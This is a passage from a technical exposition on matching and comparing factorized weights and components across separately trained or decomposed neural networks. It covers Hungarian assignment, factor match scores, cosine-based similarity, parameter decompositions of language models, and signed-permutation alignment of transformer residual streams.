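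It also helps if the reference has no very weak directions. *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* (2017) bounds how far apart two nearby factor matrices can end up after both are aligned to the same reference. The bound depends on the reference's smallest singular value, not on the gaps between singular values, so near-ties do no harm but weak directions can. If the reference has a singular value close to zero, small changes in a run can turn its matching columns by a large angle. Because these columns are short, the turn hardly affects the residual, but it makes their directions meaningless. One can avoid this by truncating all runs to the same lower rank before alignment, provided the singular values have a clear gap at the cut.

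Within a single run, aligning each checkpoint to the previous one follows gradual changes better than aligning a very early checkpoint to the last. But small errors accumulate from one alignment to the next, so the first and last checkpoints should also be compared directly.

Applying a random GL(r) transformation to the factors of one run and repeating the whole procedure can catch most mistakes in the code, whatever the number of runs. Han and colleagues applied such transformations 30 times at each of several strengths. The residuals should stay the same up to rounding error. If they change noticeably, either the balancing step is missing or R is so close to singular that rounding errors dominate.

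## Matching individual components

Orthogonal Procrustes treats components as arbitrary axes that can be rotated into each other. In some factorizations, however, the individual components are determined except for their order, sign and scale. To compare two runs, we then have to match each component in one run with its counterpart in the other, because a rotation would mix components that should stay separate.

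A CP factorization that satisfies Kruskal's condition is one such case. The formal definition in *Analysis and Approximation of the Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decomposition* (2011) applies the same reordering to all three factor matrices, so the columns of a component always move together.

Procrustes alignment can hide real differences between such factorizations. In the 2 × 2 × 2 tensor from the discussion of Kruskal's theorem, A has columns e1 and e2. Rotating these columns by 45 degrees while keeping B and C fixed gives a different tensor, but aligning A alone would undo the rotation and leave no difference.

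### Measuring the similarity of two components

Let component s of the first run have the columns a_s, b_s and c_s, and let component t of the second run have a'_t, b'_t and c'_t. The inner product of two rank-one tensors is the product of the inner products of their vectors, so the cosine between the two components is

S_st = cos(a_s, a'_t) cos(b_s, b'_t) cos(c_s, c'_t).

For a matrix pair, the formula has two cosines instead of three. For a bilinear unit, the input part must also allow for swapping u and v, as in the product distance.

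S_st does not depend on how a component splits its scale between its columns. The permitted sign changes also leave it unchanged, because signs can only flip in pairs. Taking the absolute value would be a mistake, because S_st = -1 means that one run contains the exact negative of the other's component, which is a real difference.

The sign of a single column is arbitrary, so comparing only one factor requires absolute values. *Reproducible analysis of disease space via principal components* uses them because multiplying all the entries of a principal component by -1 does not change its meaning.

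Components should be matched using a single similarity matrix that combines all factors. In the re-paired example, matching the columns of B and the rows of A separately gives two perfect scores, one with the original order and one with the order reversed. All four entries of the joint similarity matrix are zero, because no component of one factor pair shares both its input and its output with a component of the other.

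### Solving the assignment problem

We now need the one-to-one matching with the largest total similarity. Trying every order is impossible except for small r, since 16 components already have about 21 trillion orders. Greedy matching, which repeatedly takes the largest remaining entry, is fast but can miss the best solution. Consider these similarities:

| | Second run, 1 | Second run, 2 | Second run, 3 |
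|---|---|---|---|
| First run, 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| First run, 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| First run, 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Greedy matching takes 0.9, then 0.7, and is left with 0.1, for a total of 1.7. It gives component 1 its best partner, which is also the only good partner for component 3. The best assignment matches 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1, for a total of 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.2. Someone who used the greedy result would conclude that component 3 had disappeared between the runs.

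The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best assignment, in time that grows with r^3. It relies on the fact that every assignment uses exactly one entry from each row and each column. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column therefore changes the total of every assignment by the same amount, and the best one stays the best. On the example it works as follows:

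1. Turn similarities into costs by subtracting each of them from the largest, 0.9. This gives [[0, 0.1, 0.6], [0.6, 0.2, 0.3], [0.1, 0.7, 0.8]].
2. Subtract the smallest entry of each row from that row, then do the same for each column. The costs become [[0, 0.1, 0.5], [0.4, 0, 0], [0, 0.6, 0.6]].
3. Look for an assignment that uses only zeros. There is none yet, because rows 1 and 3 both have their only zero in column 1.
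4. Cover all the zeros with as few rows and columns as possible, here row 2 and column 1. The smallest uncovered entry is 0.1. Subtract it from the uncovered rows, 1 and 3, and add it to the covered column. The result is [[0, 0, 0.4], [0.5, 0, 0], [0, 0.5, 0.5]].
5. Look again, and repeat step 4 if necessary. Row 3 can now use column 1, row 1 column 2, and row 2 column 3.

No entry is negative, so any assignment made only of zeros has the lowest possible total. Many library routines minimize the total by default, so passing them similarities without changing the sign gives the worst match instead of the best.

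After finding the best assignment, we apply its order to every factor of the second run and flip signs in pairs so that matched columns point the same way. We also check the second-best assignment, which totals 1.8 in the example, well below the best total of 2.2. If two assignments had almost the same total, the identity of the components involved would be uncertain.

A synthetic tensor with known components can test the whole procedure. *muxvizpy* (2026), a library for analysing biological networks, compared its own CP algorithm with an established one on a tensor built from chosen components. After Hungarian matching and normalization of signs and scales, the two sets of factors agreed in all four modes.

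### Unequal numbers of components

The Hungarian algorithm also works when one run has more components than the other. We pad the smaller side with empty components that have zero similarity to everything, and any component matched with an empty one has no counterpart. To avoid forcing poor matches, we can also assign a fixed value, such as 0.3, to leaving a component unmatched. The algorithm then matches a weaker pair only if doing so allows better matches elsewhere.

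The average similarity depends on which run's component count we divide by. Suppose one run has 8 components, the other has 16, and all 8 reappear exactly among the 16. Dividing the total by 8 tests whether the larger run contains the smaller and gives 1, while dividing by 16 counts the extra components as disagreement and gives 0.5. Neither average can show that a component has split into two, because one-to-one matching pairs the original with only one of the halves.

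### Factor match score and Tucker's congruence coefficient

The factor match score is the average similarity under the best assignment:

FMS = max over π of (1/r) Σ_s |cos(a_s, a'_π(s))| |cos(b_s, b'_π(s))| |cos(c_s, c'_π(s))|,

where π ranges over all one-to-one matchings. Its exact form varies. Some versions also reduce a pair's contribution when the two components differ in size, and *Tensor Decompositions for Count Data that Leverage Stochastic and Deterministic Optimization* (2022) adds the cosines of the columns instead of multiplying them. The paper factorizes the same tensor from many random starting points, then uses the score to measure how close each result comes to the best model found. Because of the absolute values, the usual score treats a component and its negative as equal, so the signed similarity is safer for comparing layers.

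The factor match score is strict because it multiplies cosines, so three cosines of 0.8 give only 0.51. In *Temporal Link Prediction using Matrix and Tensor Factorizations* (2010), the components computed from very noisy tensors had an average score of around 0.52 against the correct ones, although the model predicted future links very well. The paper used greedy matching, which can give a lower score than the best matching but never a higher one. Even if the best matching also gave 0.52, that score would be compatible with good predictions, so a low factor match score does not by itself show that two factorizations work differently.

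Tucker's congruence coefficient is psychologists' name for the cosine similarity of two columns, which they have used since the 1950s to compare the factors behind questionnaire answers. Unlike a correlation, it does not subtract the means first. *ACMTF-R*, a method for combining biological datasets, applies the usual cut-offs, treating two factors as fairly similar when the absolute value is from 0.85 to 0.94 and as essentially equal when it is 0.95 or more.

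These cut-offs come from a study in which practitioners of factor analysis judged how similar pairs of factors were. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* mentions proposed cut-offs from 0.80 to 0.95 and describes most of them as rules of thumb. According to the same paper, significance tests help little because values below 0.80 are often significant even when the factors are known to differ.

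There is no good reason to apply the cut-offs unchanged to neural networks. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance even though it counts as no match on the psychologists' scale. Non-negative factors, by contrast, can have high cosines by chance. If all entries are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, two unrelated columns have a cosine of about 0.75. The cut-offs may still describe how alike two columns look to an expert, but testing whether the similarity exceeds chance requires a baseline from unrelated components of the same kind.

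### Letting components share a partner

Research on interpreting neural networks often uses mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) instead of an assignment. For each component in one set, MMCS takes the largest cosine with any component in the other, then averages these maxima. Several components can have the same best match.

In the 3-by-3 example, the largest entries of the rows are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so MMCS is 0.80. The second run's component 1 is the best match for both components 1 and 3 of the first run, and its component 3 is the best match for none. The best one-to-one assignment has an average similarity of 0.73. When both sets have the same size, MMCS is never lower than that average, because each component's best match is at least as similar as its assigned one. MMCS also depends on the direction of the comparison. The largest entries of the columns are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so MMCS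 from the second run to the first is 0.77.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose one run has 16 copies of the same component, and the other has that component once plus 15 perpendicular ones. MMCS from the first run to the second is 1, while the one-to-one average is 1/16. MMCS from the second run to the first is also 1/16, so it helps to report both directions.

*Efficient Learning of Mixed Membership Models* (2017) raises the same objection to matching each column independently with the one at the smallest angle. It instead uses orthogonal Procrustes to match all the columns at once. If the columns are linearly independent and the two matrices differ only in column order, this recovers the permutation exactly. With noise, it generally returns a rotation that mixes columns and must then be rounded to a permutation.

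Letting several components share a match is useful when a component in one run has legitimately split into several in the other. MMCS can then count all the parts as matched, while a one-to-one assignment leaves some unmatched. But one-to-one matching is better for testing whether two runs have the same set of components.

### When reordering is not enough

None of these scores is valid for a plain matrix pair, whose components are not unique. The best order cannot align the rotated pair with the reference pair, although their products are identical. Each column of the rotated B has an absolute cosine of 0.894 with e1 and 0.447 with e2. Both possible orders therefore give the same mean cosine,

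(0.894 + 0.447)/2 = 0.67.

Comparing whole components gives a worse result because it multiplies the cosines for B and A. The joint similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.5. MMCS gives 0.67 from the reference columns to the rotated ones and 0.89 in the other direction. Comparing the products or aligning with Procrustes correctly gives a perfect match.

The matching fails because it can undo only reorderings and sign flips, and almost no gauge transformations are of this kind. At rank 2, reorderings and sign flips can undo a rotation only if its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. At any rank, signed permutations are isolated points in the continuous groups O(r) and GL(r), so a randomly chosen gauge transformation has probability zero of being one. In a typical rotation of 16 axes, the entries of R are around 0.25 in size. If the columns of B are perpendicular and equally long, these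 entries are the cosines used for matching, and no reordering can make the cosines of all matched pairs close to 1.

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaire factors. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* warns that two groups with identical factor structures can show very different loadings, and tells researchers to rotate one solution towards the other before judging similarity. *Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes* notes that researchers typically compute Tucker's coefficient after an orthogonal Procrustes rotation. For balanced matrix pairs, the possible rotations include every signed permutation, so no separate matching step is needed.

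A matrix factorization does not determine its individual components without an additional rule. The SVD provides such a rule if the singular values are well separated. Assignment can then match components that swap places in the ordering between runs, but it cannot undo the mixing that is possible when singular values are nearly equal. A training objective can also single out particular components, as in the parameter decompositions discussed below.

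### Eigenvectors of separately trained bilinear networks

For bilinear layers, one can avoid matching hidden units by computing components from the function itself. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, and write that output as x^T Q x. Q is a weighted sum of the matrices uv^T from all hidden units. Only its symmetric part affects the output, so they keep that part and decompose it as

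Q = Σ_i λ_i q_i q_i^T.

The output is then Σ_i λ_i (q_i·x)^2, where the eigenvectors q_i are perpendicular and their eigenvalues λ_i are real. Since the function determines the symmetric matrix Q, every factorization of the layer gives the same eigenvectors, except that their signs are arbitrary and eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues are not unique.

Pearce and colleagues compared separately trained networks. Each network had an embedding, one bilinear layer and an output layer, and learned to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers paired eigenvectors by their position in the eigenvalue ordering and averaged the cosine similarities over all digits and five runs. The strongest eigenvectors had an average similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the size of the network, and larger networks generally had higher similarities.

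This is substantial agreement, but a cosine of 0.8 is still an angle of 37 degrees. Pairing by position may also understate the agreement, because two eigenvalues of similar size can swap order between runs. The agreement probably depends on training conditions too. Without noise in the training images, the eigenvectors concentrated on certain outlying pixels, and adding noise made them look more like digits. Networks trained without noise might therefore agree less across runs.

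It is also unclear how far the result extends to large language models. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that deployed models still use gated layers with a nonlinear function. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed this function from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama during fine-tuning on 400 million tokens, which raised its loss by about 0.05, so the survey's conclusion that obtaining a bilinear layer requires training from scratch seems too strong. But they did not repeat the comparison across runs for language models of this kind.

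Later work on these networks compares the whole function instead of matching eigenvectors. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define a tensor similarity that equals 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. It is a cosine whose inner product is the average inner product of the two networks' outputs on inputs from a standard normal distribution. For two bilinear layers without biases, this works out to

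Σ_s Σ_t (d_s·d'_t) [(u_s·u'_t)(v_s·v'_t) + (u_s·v'_t)(v_s·u'_t) + (u_s·v_s)(u'_t·v'_t)],

where d_s is the column of D that belongs to unit s. The first two terms are those of the product distance. The third accounts for the average output of each unit, which is u_s·v_s. As with the product distance, no matching is necessary, and a recursive algorithm extends the calculation to several layers.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that comparing weights directly may work along one training run but fails for differently trained models. Their experiments on forgetting and modular addition compare stages of one training run, so they do not update the earlier result for separate initializations. A single similarity score also cannot identify which components correspond, although computing it for one output at a time can locate a change.

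### Repeated decompositions of one language model

Two recent studies compare components across seeds by decomposing the same trained network twice, with a different seed each time. Any disagreement therefore comes from the decomposition method, and neither study shows whether two separately trained language models learn the same components.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents UV^T, where V is an input direction and U an output direction. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows and columns, so many different sets of them would add up to the same matrix. Training narrows the choice by aiming for a set in which as few subcomponents as possible are necessary on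 any input, and in which removing the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, does not change the model's output. During training, the method searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

They repeated the decomposition with a different seed and computed MMCS. For comparison, they did the same with transcoders, which are networks that approximate a layer using a larger set of rarely active features. Some transcoders were trained to preserve the model's final output, as VPD is, and others were trained to reproduce each layer's activations, which is more usual.

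| Objects compared across seeds | MMCS | MMCS before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD output directions U | 0.481 | 0.126 |
| VPD input directions V | 0.516 | 0.130 |
| VPD rank-one subcomponents | 0.283 | 0.012 |
| Per-layer transcoders, final output | 0.439 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders, final output | 0.347 | |
| Transcoders, layer activations | 0.806 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders, layer activations | 0.608 | |

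The baselines measure the similarity expected by chance. The model's internal vectors have 768 entries, and the best match among 2,000 random vectors of that length has a cosine of about 0.12 with any given vector. The rank-one figure is 23 times its baseline, compared with about four times for U and V separately. It is lower than the other figures because it is the product of two cosines. The two decompositions therefore agree far more than expected by chance, but most subcomponents have no close copy in the other run.

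Another row, labeled "cross-model", has a value of 0.318 and covers components made of several subcomponents. The discussion of seeds does not define the term, but the preceding analysis uses it for differently sized decompositions of the same language model. The row therefore probably compares two decompositions of one network rather than two language models.

The preceding analysis measures how often components split. Among the features of a small transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large, where a match is a cosine above 0.5 between output directions. For VPD, only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match in a larger decomposition. The difference may partly reflect the threshold. If the best match of a VPD subcomponent is typically around 0.5, many subcomponents have no match and therefore cannot have two. However, Bushnaq and colleagues found qualitatively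 similar results at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, so the threshold is less likely to explain the whole difference.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of the same language model that process chosen inputs. For the seed test, they chose two short prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". A catch-all component for each matrix absorbed everything that these prompts do not use. They ran the decomposition from two seeds and paired each active subcomponent with the one from the other run whose matrix UV^T had the highest cosine similarity to its own, so subcomponents could share a partner. Then they compared the U and V vectors within each pair.

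They report strong overall agreement, well above a baseline from untrained subcomponents. The input directions were highly similar, and the output directions were somewhat less consistent in the query and key matrices. They also decomposed the model on each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions.

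Vigouroux and Sharkey compare their results with the VPD values of 0.48 and 0.51, but the matching rules differ. They choose one partner for the whole subcomponent, whereas MMCS computed separately for U and V may choose a different partner for each. Their rule is stricter, so it cannot explain their higher agreement, but their easier task might. The same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition and 77 in the targeted one, because the targeted method merges subcomponents that always act together on the chosen inputs. Agreement on two prompts is therefore weak evidence about a decomposition of the whole model.

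### Does agreement across seeds show that components are correct?

Vigouroux and Sharkey treat agreement between seeds as a consistency check, reasoning that different seeds should lead to similar circuits if the method finds identifiable mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this agreement. Many different solutions work equally well in a neural network, and there might likewise be many optimal sets of components, all equally faithful to the network's computation. They consider consistency desirable but faithfulness more important. The disagreement is more about emphasis than principle, since Sharkey is an author of both papers and the targeted study also lists reasons why good decompositions may differ.

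Agreement alone doesn't show that the components are correct, because a method can reach the same arbitrary answer every time. The SVD of a matrix with distinct singular values always gives the same components, but only because it requires them to be perpendicular, and the network's computation may not have that structure. In practice, the transcoders trained on layer activations agreed best across seeds, at 0.81, but VPD reproduced the model's output better for a given number of active components.

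What disagreement means depends on whether the right answer is unique. For a CP factorization that satisfies Kruskal's condition, two runs that fit the same tensor exactly must find the same components, so a mismatch proves that at least one of them has not found an exact fit. Parameter decomposition has no established theorem of this kind. Vigouroux and Sharkey give five possible causes of a mismatch:

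- The subcomponents may reproduce the model's outputs by a different computation from the one it actually uses.
- Directions may drift together. For example, the query and key subcomponents may both rotate and still recognize each other, much as in the gauge freedom of attention. This would explain why their output directions agreed less.
- A mechanism may have a rank above one. Its subcomponents then have the same freedom as the components of a matrix pair, and only their sum is meaningful.
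- A narrow choice of inputs may merge subcomponents that belong to different mechanisms.
- The optimization may not have finished.

The third cause would be harmless. If it explained most of the disagreement, grouping subcomponents into whole mechanisms should raise the agreement considerably. Bushnaq and colleagues report a score of 0.318 for grouped components and 0.283 for single ones. If the "cross-model" row does compare two decompositions of the same network, this small increase suggests that higher-rank mechanisms are not the main cause. However, the grouping may also differ between seeds, which would hide part of the effect.

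Redundancy could also make agreement misleading. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which was enough on its own. Because the method favours few active components, its decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. Decompositions from two seeds could therefore agree because both kept the same copy of the mechanism and missed the other. They could also disagree, even though both reproduce the output, if they kept different copies.

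Testing the components by intervention avoids some of these problems. In a 12-block model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions elsewhere barely changed. The decomposition was not optimized for such swaps, so this is better evidence of faithfulness than a match between seeds, although they tried only two pairs. Repeating the edits with decompositions from several seeds would address the dispute directly. If poorly matched decompositions supported the edits equally well, that would favour the view that many decompositions are equally faithful.

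Anyone comparing two training runs with such components should first decompose one of the networks twice. Two VPD decompositions of the same model had a rank-one similarity of only 0.28. A similarity of 0.28 between networks from two runs would therefore be no evidence that the networks differ, even if they shared their outer coordinates.

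## Comparing networks trained from scratch

Networks trained from scratch do not share outer coordinates, so we have to align these coordinates before comparing the products. Aligning the rank spaces first would not help, because every entry of the Procrustes matrix M = B2^T B1 + A2 A1^T is a sum over the outer coordinates, and each term would multiply unrelated values if those coordinates were not aligned.

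In a transformer, most of the outer coordinates belong to the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. All layers share this vector, so a single map Q has to relate the two networks' streams. Each feed-forward layer also has hidden units of its own, which need a separate permutation P. The order of work is:

1. Estimate Q and the permutations from the weights or activations of the whole networks.
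2. Check them on inputs or layers that the estimate did not use.
3. Apply them to every factor that reads or writes the mapped coordinates.
4. Compare the products, then balance the factors and align the rank spaces, as for two adapters on the same base.

### How the factors change

Suppose an orthogonal matrix Q maps the second network's stream x2 into the first network's coordinates, so that Qx2 is close to x1. A matrix W that reads the stream becomes WQ^T, which gives the same output because Wx2 = (WQ^T)(Qx2). A matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW. If W = BA, only A changes in the first case, to AQ^T, and only B changes in the second, to QB. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) derives these rules for LoRA adapters.

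| Matrix or product | W becomes | B becomes | A becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads from the stream | WQ^T | B | AQ^T |
| Writes to the stream | QW | QB | A |
| Feed-forward, stream to hidden units | PWQ^T | PB | AQ^T |
| Feed-forward, hidden units to stream | QWP^T | QB | AP^T |
| Value-output product of a head | QWQ^T | QB | AQ^T |

A bias that writes to the stream changes from b to Qb. To compare adapters on a head's query matrix across two separately trained base models, we also need the matrix S that aligns the two heads, and B becomes SB. This is because the query matrix's outputs are the head's inner coordinates, which are the rank space of W_Q^T W_K but outer coordinates for the adapter's own factors.

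Fitting a separate map to each layer would remove real differences. The re-paired product, 4e1e2^T + e2e1^T, becomes the reference product, 4e1e1^T + e2e2^T, if we swap the first two input coordinates. For a value-output product, the same swap must also apply to the outputs, which gives 4e2e1^T + e1e2^T instead. No orthogonal Q can turn the re-paired product into the reference, because QWQ^T is symmetric only if W is, and only the reference is symmetric. A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional stream has about 8.4 million parameters, half as many as a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has entries, so one layer is too little data to estimate it.

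### Which outer maps are exact

An outer map is exact if changing the weights can compensate for it completely. The linear layers can compensate for any invertible map, but the normalization layers, which rescale the stream before it enters each layer, allow fewer maps.

RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen models use, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotating a vector does not change its root mean square, but it does interfere with the gains. With gains of 1 and 2 on two coordinates, a rotation of 45 degrees would require the gain matrix

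[[1.5, -0.5], [-0.5, 1.5]],

which RMSNorm cannot store because it has only one number per coordinate. A reordering just reorders the gains. Flipping the sign of a coordinate does not affect its gain at all. The exact orthogonal maps are therefore the signed permutations.

Sweeney proves that there are no others unless two coordinates have equal gains in every normalization layer on the stream. In five public checkpoints, up to 345 coordinates had tied gains within a single layer, but no pair was tied in every normalization layer.

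LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing, so the signs of individual coordinates can't be flipped separately. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and becomes (1, -1) after subtraction. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate first gives (3, -1), which has mean 1 and becomes (2, -2) instead of (1, 1). Flipping all signs together works if LayerNorm's bias also changes sign. The exact maps are therefore permutations, with or without a flip of all signs.

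Sweeney tested these rules by relabelling seven models. Permitted maps changed the logits (the models' raw output scores) by at most 0.00013, while independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by about 106.

Full rotations become exact once we absorb the gains into the neighbouring weights. If γ is the vector of gains, a matrix W that reads the normalized vector becomes W diag(γ), and RMSNorm keeps no gains of its own. In a factorization, A becomes A diag(γ). Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, also give the conversion for LayerNorm:

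- Every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied on the left by I - 11^T/d, where 1 is the vector of ones, so that its outputs already have mean zero.
- The LayerNorm bias β moves into the next layer's bias as Wβ.

If the network uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its output scores, we first have to store two copies, because we fold the final gains into only the output copy.

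Absorbing the gains is advisable even when signed permutations would be enough. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of every matrix that reads its output leaves the function unchanged, so A diag(γ) is comparable between networks but A alone is not. Normalization also removes the scale of the whole stream, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, so doubling everything that writes to the stream, embeddings included, leaves the function almost unchanged.

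After absorption, the choice of map depends on the question. Signed permutations are still exact and keep each coordinate separate, so they suit claims about particular coordinates. Rotations can match the streams more closely, but they turn one coordinate into a mixture of many.

### Matching coordinates that may have opposite signs

To find a signed permutation, Sweeney runs the same text through both models and records their residual streams. Sweeney then centres each coordinate and computes a matrix C, where C_ij is the inner product, over all tokens, of coordinate i in the first model and coordinate j in the second. Solving an assignment problem gives the permutation π that maximizes the sum of |C_iπ(i)|, and Sweeney flips each coordinate whose matched entry is negative.

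Without the absolute value, the matching fails however much text we use. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates keep their order but both change sign:

C = [[-1, 0], [0, -1]].

The correct order has a signed total of -2 and the swapped order has a total of 0, so maximizing the signed total picks the swapped order. With absolute values, the totals are 2 and 0, so maximizing picks the correct order. Sweeney proves that when coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two change sign, signed matching can recover only the coordinates that keep their sign. If the signs are random, that is about half of the coordinates.

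The prediction held in tests that applied known random relabellings to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Signed matching recovered 49.4% to 49.9% of the permutation, while sign-aware matching recovered 100%. Exact recovery needed only 22 to 500 tokens, depending on the model.

Wrong signs also ruin an adapter. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify film-review sentences from SST-2 as positive or negative, then relabelled the base model and transferred the adapter to it.

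| Transfer of the adapter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 |
| Relabelled model, signed permutation | 0.944 |
| Relabelled model, permutation without signs | 0.523 |
| Relabelled model, adapter left unchanged | 0.622 |
| Relabelled model, no adapter | 0.525 |

The product distance shows why. A column with the wrong sign differs from the correct column by twice its length, so it adds four times its squared norm to the squared distance. If half the signs are wrong at random, the expected squared distance is 2||ΔW||^2, where ΔW is the adapter's update. Two perpendicular updates of this size have the same squared distance, so on average, permuting the columns without correcting their signs gives the model an update unrelated to the correct one.

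These experiments compare a model with a relabelled copy of itself, so an exact match exists. They confirm the transformation rules and show which matching method works in that case, but separately trained networks may have no exact match.

### How much separately pretrained models correspond

Sweeney fitted maps between the residual streams of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from different pretraining runs, and tested them on held-out text. R^2, which is 1 for perfect prediction and negative when a map predicts worse than the mean, was -0.97 with the coordinates left in place and still below -0.7 with the best signed permutation. Relabelling whole coordinates therefore does not align these two models. A rotation reached 0.15, and an unrestricted linear map reached 0.47, which still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

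A few coordinates do correspond. Sweeney kept only those that matched the same partner with the same sign on several kinds of text, including mathematics problems and code. Between the two 0.5B models, 28 of 896 coordinates passed, 10 of them with a negative sign. Sweeney tested these ten by shifting each coordinate by eight standard deviations and comparing the effects on the two models' outputs. The effects had a mean correlation of 0.185 with the fitted sign applied and -0.010 without it. In the other two pairs of models, about 0.5% and 1% of coordinates passed. Many negative signs in a fitted map prove nothing by themselves, since 49.7% of signs were still negative after Sweeney shuffled the tokens to destroy any real correspondence.

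In Sweeney's tests of models fine-tuned from the same base, by contrast, between 96.2% and 100% of coordinates still matched the coordinate with the same number, and leaving coordinates in place usually worked at least as well as a fitted map. Checking whether two models share a base before aligning them is therefore worthwhile. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at every coordinate, a sibling of that parent at 91.5% of coordinates, and a model from the earlier Qwen2 generation at 0.2%.

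Rotations look more successful in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), which compares nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed and applied it to the activations of the others. At most depths, its reconstructions were less accurate than using the mean activation. With one rotation fitted at each depth, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. McCann concludes that the networks compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

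This conclusion is too strong. In McCann's smaller model, a two-layer transformer that checks brackets, the autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that a rotation can match the covariances. The individual features agreed much less, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 across seeds after rotation. Procrustes would also return a random-looking rotation between two unrelated networks, so the rotations' random appearance is not evidence of a shared function.

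McCann also compared the bracket model's weights directly, training five seeds with identical, frozen input and output weights and searching over the network's known symmetries for the best alignment of the rest. Three of the four later seeds gave almost exactly the same outputs as the first. But in every pair, at least one weight matrix had a mean squared difference above 0.26, and McCann had set the limit for a match at 0.001. The effects of deleting single components had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69 across seeds. These networks behave alike but do not appear to be copies in different coordinates, although the search may have missed a better alignment.

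### Chaining matches over checkpoints

Aligning neighbouring checkpoints can also connect the final checkpoints of two different runs, if both runs started from the same base. Multiplying the signed permutations from all the steps gives a map from one final checkpoint to the other.

Sweeney tested this on nine fine-tuning runs each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using three datasets and three seeds. Every run began with a known random relabelling of the base model, and Sweeney saved a checkpoint every two steps. For each of 18 pairs of runs, the chain leads from the end of one run back to the shared base and forward to the end of the other. The table shows the average percentage of coordinates matched correctly.

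| Model | Training steps | Direct match | Chained match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 | 61.3 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,500 | 60.3 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 70.8 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,500 | 70.3 | 66.9 |

The advantage on Llama disappeared in the longer runs because an error in one step carries into every later step. In the worst chain, two of the 750 steps misplaced 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 coordinates. Almost all later steps were exact, but the final map was correct for only 0.29% of coordinates. Such failures are detectable. In the two bad steps, the signs agreed with the true signs at close to chance level. Even when the truth is unknown, a step that suddenly moves most coordinates between neighbouring checkpoints is suspicious.

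A chain over 1,500 steps also needs 1,502 matches instead of one. Chaining was unnecessary in this benchmark because training did not relabel anything, and keeping the map from the start of each run gave 100%. Chaining is useful when that initial map is unknown or when someone may have relabelled a checkpoint. It cannot connect two networks trained from different random starting values, because the two runs do not share a starting network.

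### Weight, activation and learned matching

For networks without a common ancestor, researchers often judge an outer map by averaging the weights. If θ1 and θ2 are the aligned weights of two networks and L is the loss, the loss barrier is the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

L(λθ1 + (1 - λ)θ2) - λL(θ1) - (1 - λ)L(θ2).

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. For two copies of one network, the barrier is zero when the alignment is exact, since the weights then coincide. Without exact alignment, averaging the weights mixes unrelated coordinates. Sweeney measured a barrier of 6.36 between TinyLlama and a relabelled copy, 6.47 after an alignment that ignored signs, and 0.00 after one that included them.

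Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, compare three ways to find the map between independently trained networks.

Weight matching needs no data. It finds one rotation for the residual stream by applying Procrustes to the weights that read from and write to it. It matches attention heads by the distances between their query-key and value-output products, which do not depend on each head's inner coordinates. It then matches feed-forward units by their incoming and outgoing weights, which is an assignment problem. These steps depend on one another because comparing two heads requires the rotation, and most of the matrices used to find the rotation have rows that must be matched first. One can start with the token embeddings, whose rows already match because both networks use the same vocabulary. Li and Shen note that one can then repeat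 the steps in turn.

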